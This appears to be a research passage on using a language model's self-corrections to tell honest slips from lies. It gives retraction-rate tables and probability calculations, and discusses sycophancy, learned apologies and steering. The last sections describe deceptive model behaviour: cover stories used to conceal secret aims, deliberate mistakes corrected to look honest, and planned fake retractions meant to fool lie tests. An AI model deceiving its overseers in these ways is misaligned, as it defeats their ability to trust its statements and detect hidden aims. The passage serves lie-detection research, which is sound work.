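| Slips repaired | Lies repaired | Chance that a repaired statement is a slip | Chance that an unrepaired statement is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Olmo2-7B, parents) | 2% | 43% | 50% |
| 26% (Llama3.1-8B, birthplaces) | 2% | 93% | 57% |
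| 26% (Llama3.1-8B, birthplaces) | 15% | 63% | 53% |
| 53% (Llama3.1-70B, birthplaces) | 2% | 96% | 68% |

How strongly a repair points to a slip rather than a lie depends heavily on how often the model takes back lies, which is also the rate that takes the most data to measure. Even if a model took back none of 150 lies, its true rate of taking back lies could still be as high as 2%, using the usual 95% upper confidence limit.

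Slips and lies are unlikely to be equally common. If a model made nine slips for every lie, and repaired 26% of slips and 2% of lies as in the original results, 99% of repaired statements would be slips. Only 13% of unrepaired statements would be lies, so treating every unrepaired falsehood as a lie would usually be wrong.

The calculation also assumes that every statement is a slip or a lie. Suppose there were also 100 false statements that the model believed, and it corrected 10% of them. Then 68% of the repaired statements would be slips, and 37% of the unrepaired ones would be lies. The researcher therefore has to find out what the model believed before interpreting any repair.

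Repeating the test might make the absence of a repair more informative. If each slip had a 26% chance of repair every time the model continued from it, a slip would go unrepaired in ten continuations only 5% of the time, compared with 82% for a lie. Ten continuations without a repair would then make a lie about 94% likely. But if the model always repaired the same 26% of its slips and never repaired the rest, repetition would add almost nothing. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because every continuation starts from the same text and the same activations, including whatever the model represents about its answer.

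### Apologies that models learn to make

A model may apologise because developers trained it to, and not because it registered a conflict. In a forum post from 2024–25, a developer of AI companions described chatbots that would invite users to go bowling or claim to have been skiing with a user's friend, and that often invented more when questioned. The developer trained them on examples in which the chatbot apologised, said "I misspoke" and explained that it was an AI. The post reports a marked improvement but gives no figures.

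A speaker who says "I misspoke" is claiming to have slipped. The bowling invitation was probably not a slip, since the chatbot was imitating how people talk and seems to have produced the sort of sentence it was set to produce. The developer also proposed training models to break off in a similar way after starting a forbidden answer. A model trained this way could apologise for an answer it had set out to give.

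One remedy is to check whether the apologies follow errors. If the model says "I misspoke" after true statements nearly as often as after false ones, the phrase is a habit. Researchers can also look for a low probe score before the apology begins, and check whether the rest of the reply uses the corrected fact. A reply fails this last check if the model apologises for calling Sydney the capital but still sends the traveller there to see the national parliament.

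Models can also learn not to correct themselves. *Physics of Language Models* points out that people who notice a mistake while writing an article usually delete it, so published text seldom shows an error followed by its correction. A model trained on such text could leave its slips uncorrected without being deceptive.

### Agreeing with a user who has doubts

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes sycophancy, in which chatbots agree with a user's mistaken opinion regardless of how they would normally answer. If a model withdraws its claim after a user writes "Sydney? Really?", it may only be agreeing with the user. A repair test should therefore score only what the model writes before the user's next message. The opening message can also express doubt, so it should be the same for slips and lies.

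If an experiment needs a follow-up question, researchers can also ask it after true statements and count how many the model retracts. Cooney took a similar precaution when training a probe on answers to "did you lie?", by discarding cases where an honest model falsely confessed.

### Errors the model never made, and replies that stop too soon

A model may treat a planted error differently from its own slips. Researchers can avoid this problem by restarting the model after an error it made itself and keeping everything before that point unchanged, so that the model computes the same activations as it did the first time. Even a small change, such as removing an introductory sentence, can turn a natural error into a partly planted one.

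The true statements used for comparison raise the same issue. The models Yang and Jia tested gave so few right answers that the researchers added some from a reference list. The rate at which a model wrongly retracts right answers was therefore measured partly on answers it hadn't given.

Many replies also end before the model has a chance to correct anything, and leaving them out would bias the sample towards answers that the model doubted. When Yang and Jia steered Llama towards believing its answers to the birthplace questions, it stopped right after 99% of them, compared with 74% without steering and 0.2% when they steered it towards disbelief. A reply that ends early is therefore more likely to contain an answer that the model believes.

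A better solution is to set tasks that need more text after the statement, such as a two-week itinerary, and to require the same minimum length for slips and lies. Yang and Jia suggest longer tasks, such as naming 15 politicians born in New York City, as a next step for research on retraction. Adding a word to force a model to continue can change how often it retracts, so researchers should report those results separately.

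### Models trained to retract, or to pretend to

Training a model to retract more errors could make a repair either more or less informative. After fine-tuning on the birthplace questions, Llama's retraction rate reached about 85%. If the retraction rate for lies stayed at 2%, a repaired statement would be a slip 98% of the time, and an unrepaired one would be a lie 86% of the time. But Li and colleagues found that training a model to admit factual errors also led it to admit secret aims. If the training raised the retraction rate for lies to 60%, a repaired statement would be a slip only 58% of the time. Researchers would have to measure the retraction rates for both slips and lies again after any such training.

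A developer can also change how often a model retracts its answers without training it. Yang and Jia used a separate probe to find answers that were probably wrong, and steered Llama only on those. This raised retraction from 26% to 74% of wrong answers, and 81% of the answers it retracted were wrong. Someone testing the finished product would see a model that often corrects itself, although the corrections depended on the separate probe. Testers should therefore record any such additions and ideally run the test without them.

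Feigned repair is harder to deal with. Li and colleagues gave some models a harmless cover story to offer if they accidentally revealed that they had a secret aim. Even after being trained to make honest admissions, the models used the cover story in 10% to 32% of interrogations, depending on the task. A model could also make a trivial mistake on purpose and correct it to seem honest, or replace one lie with a less obvious one. A test can deal with deliberate mistakes by scoring only the statement in question, and with replacement lies by checking the new statement against the model's known belief.

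Neither check would catch a model that planned to state a falsehood and then withdraw it. To measure how often such models could fool the test, one team could train models to fake repairs while another tried to detect them, as Cooney recommends for lie detectors. The second team would need to look for signs of the planned correction before the false statement appeared, because the finished reply could be identical to one containing a real slip.
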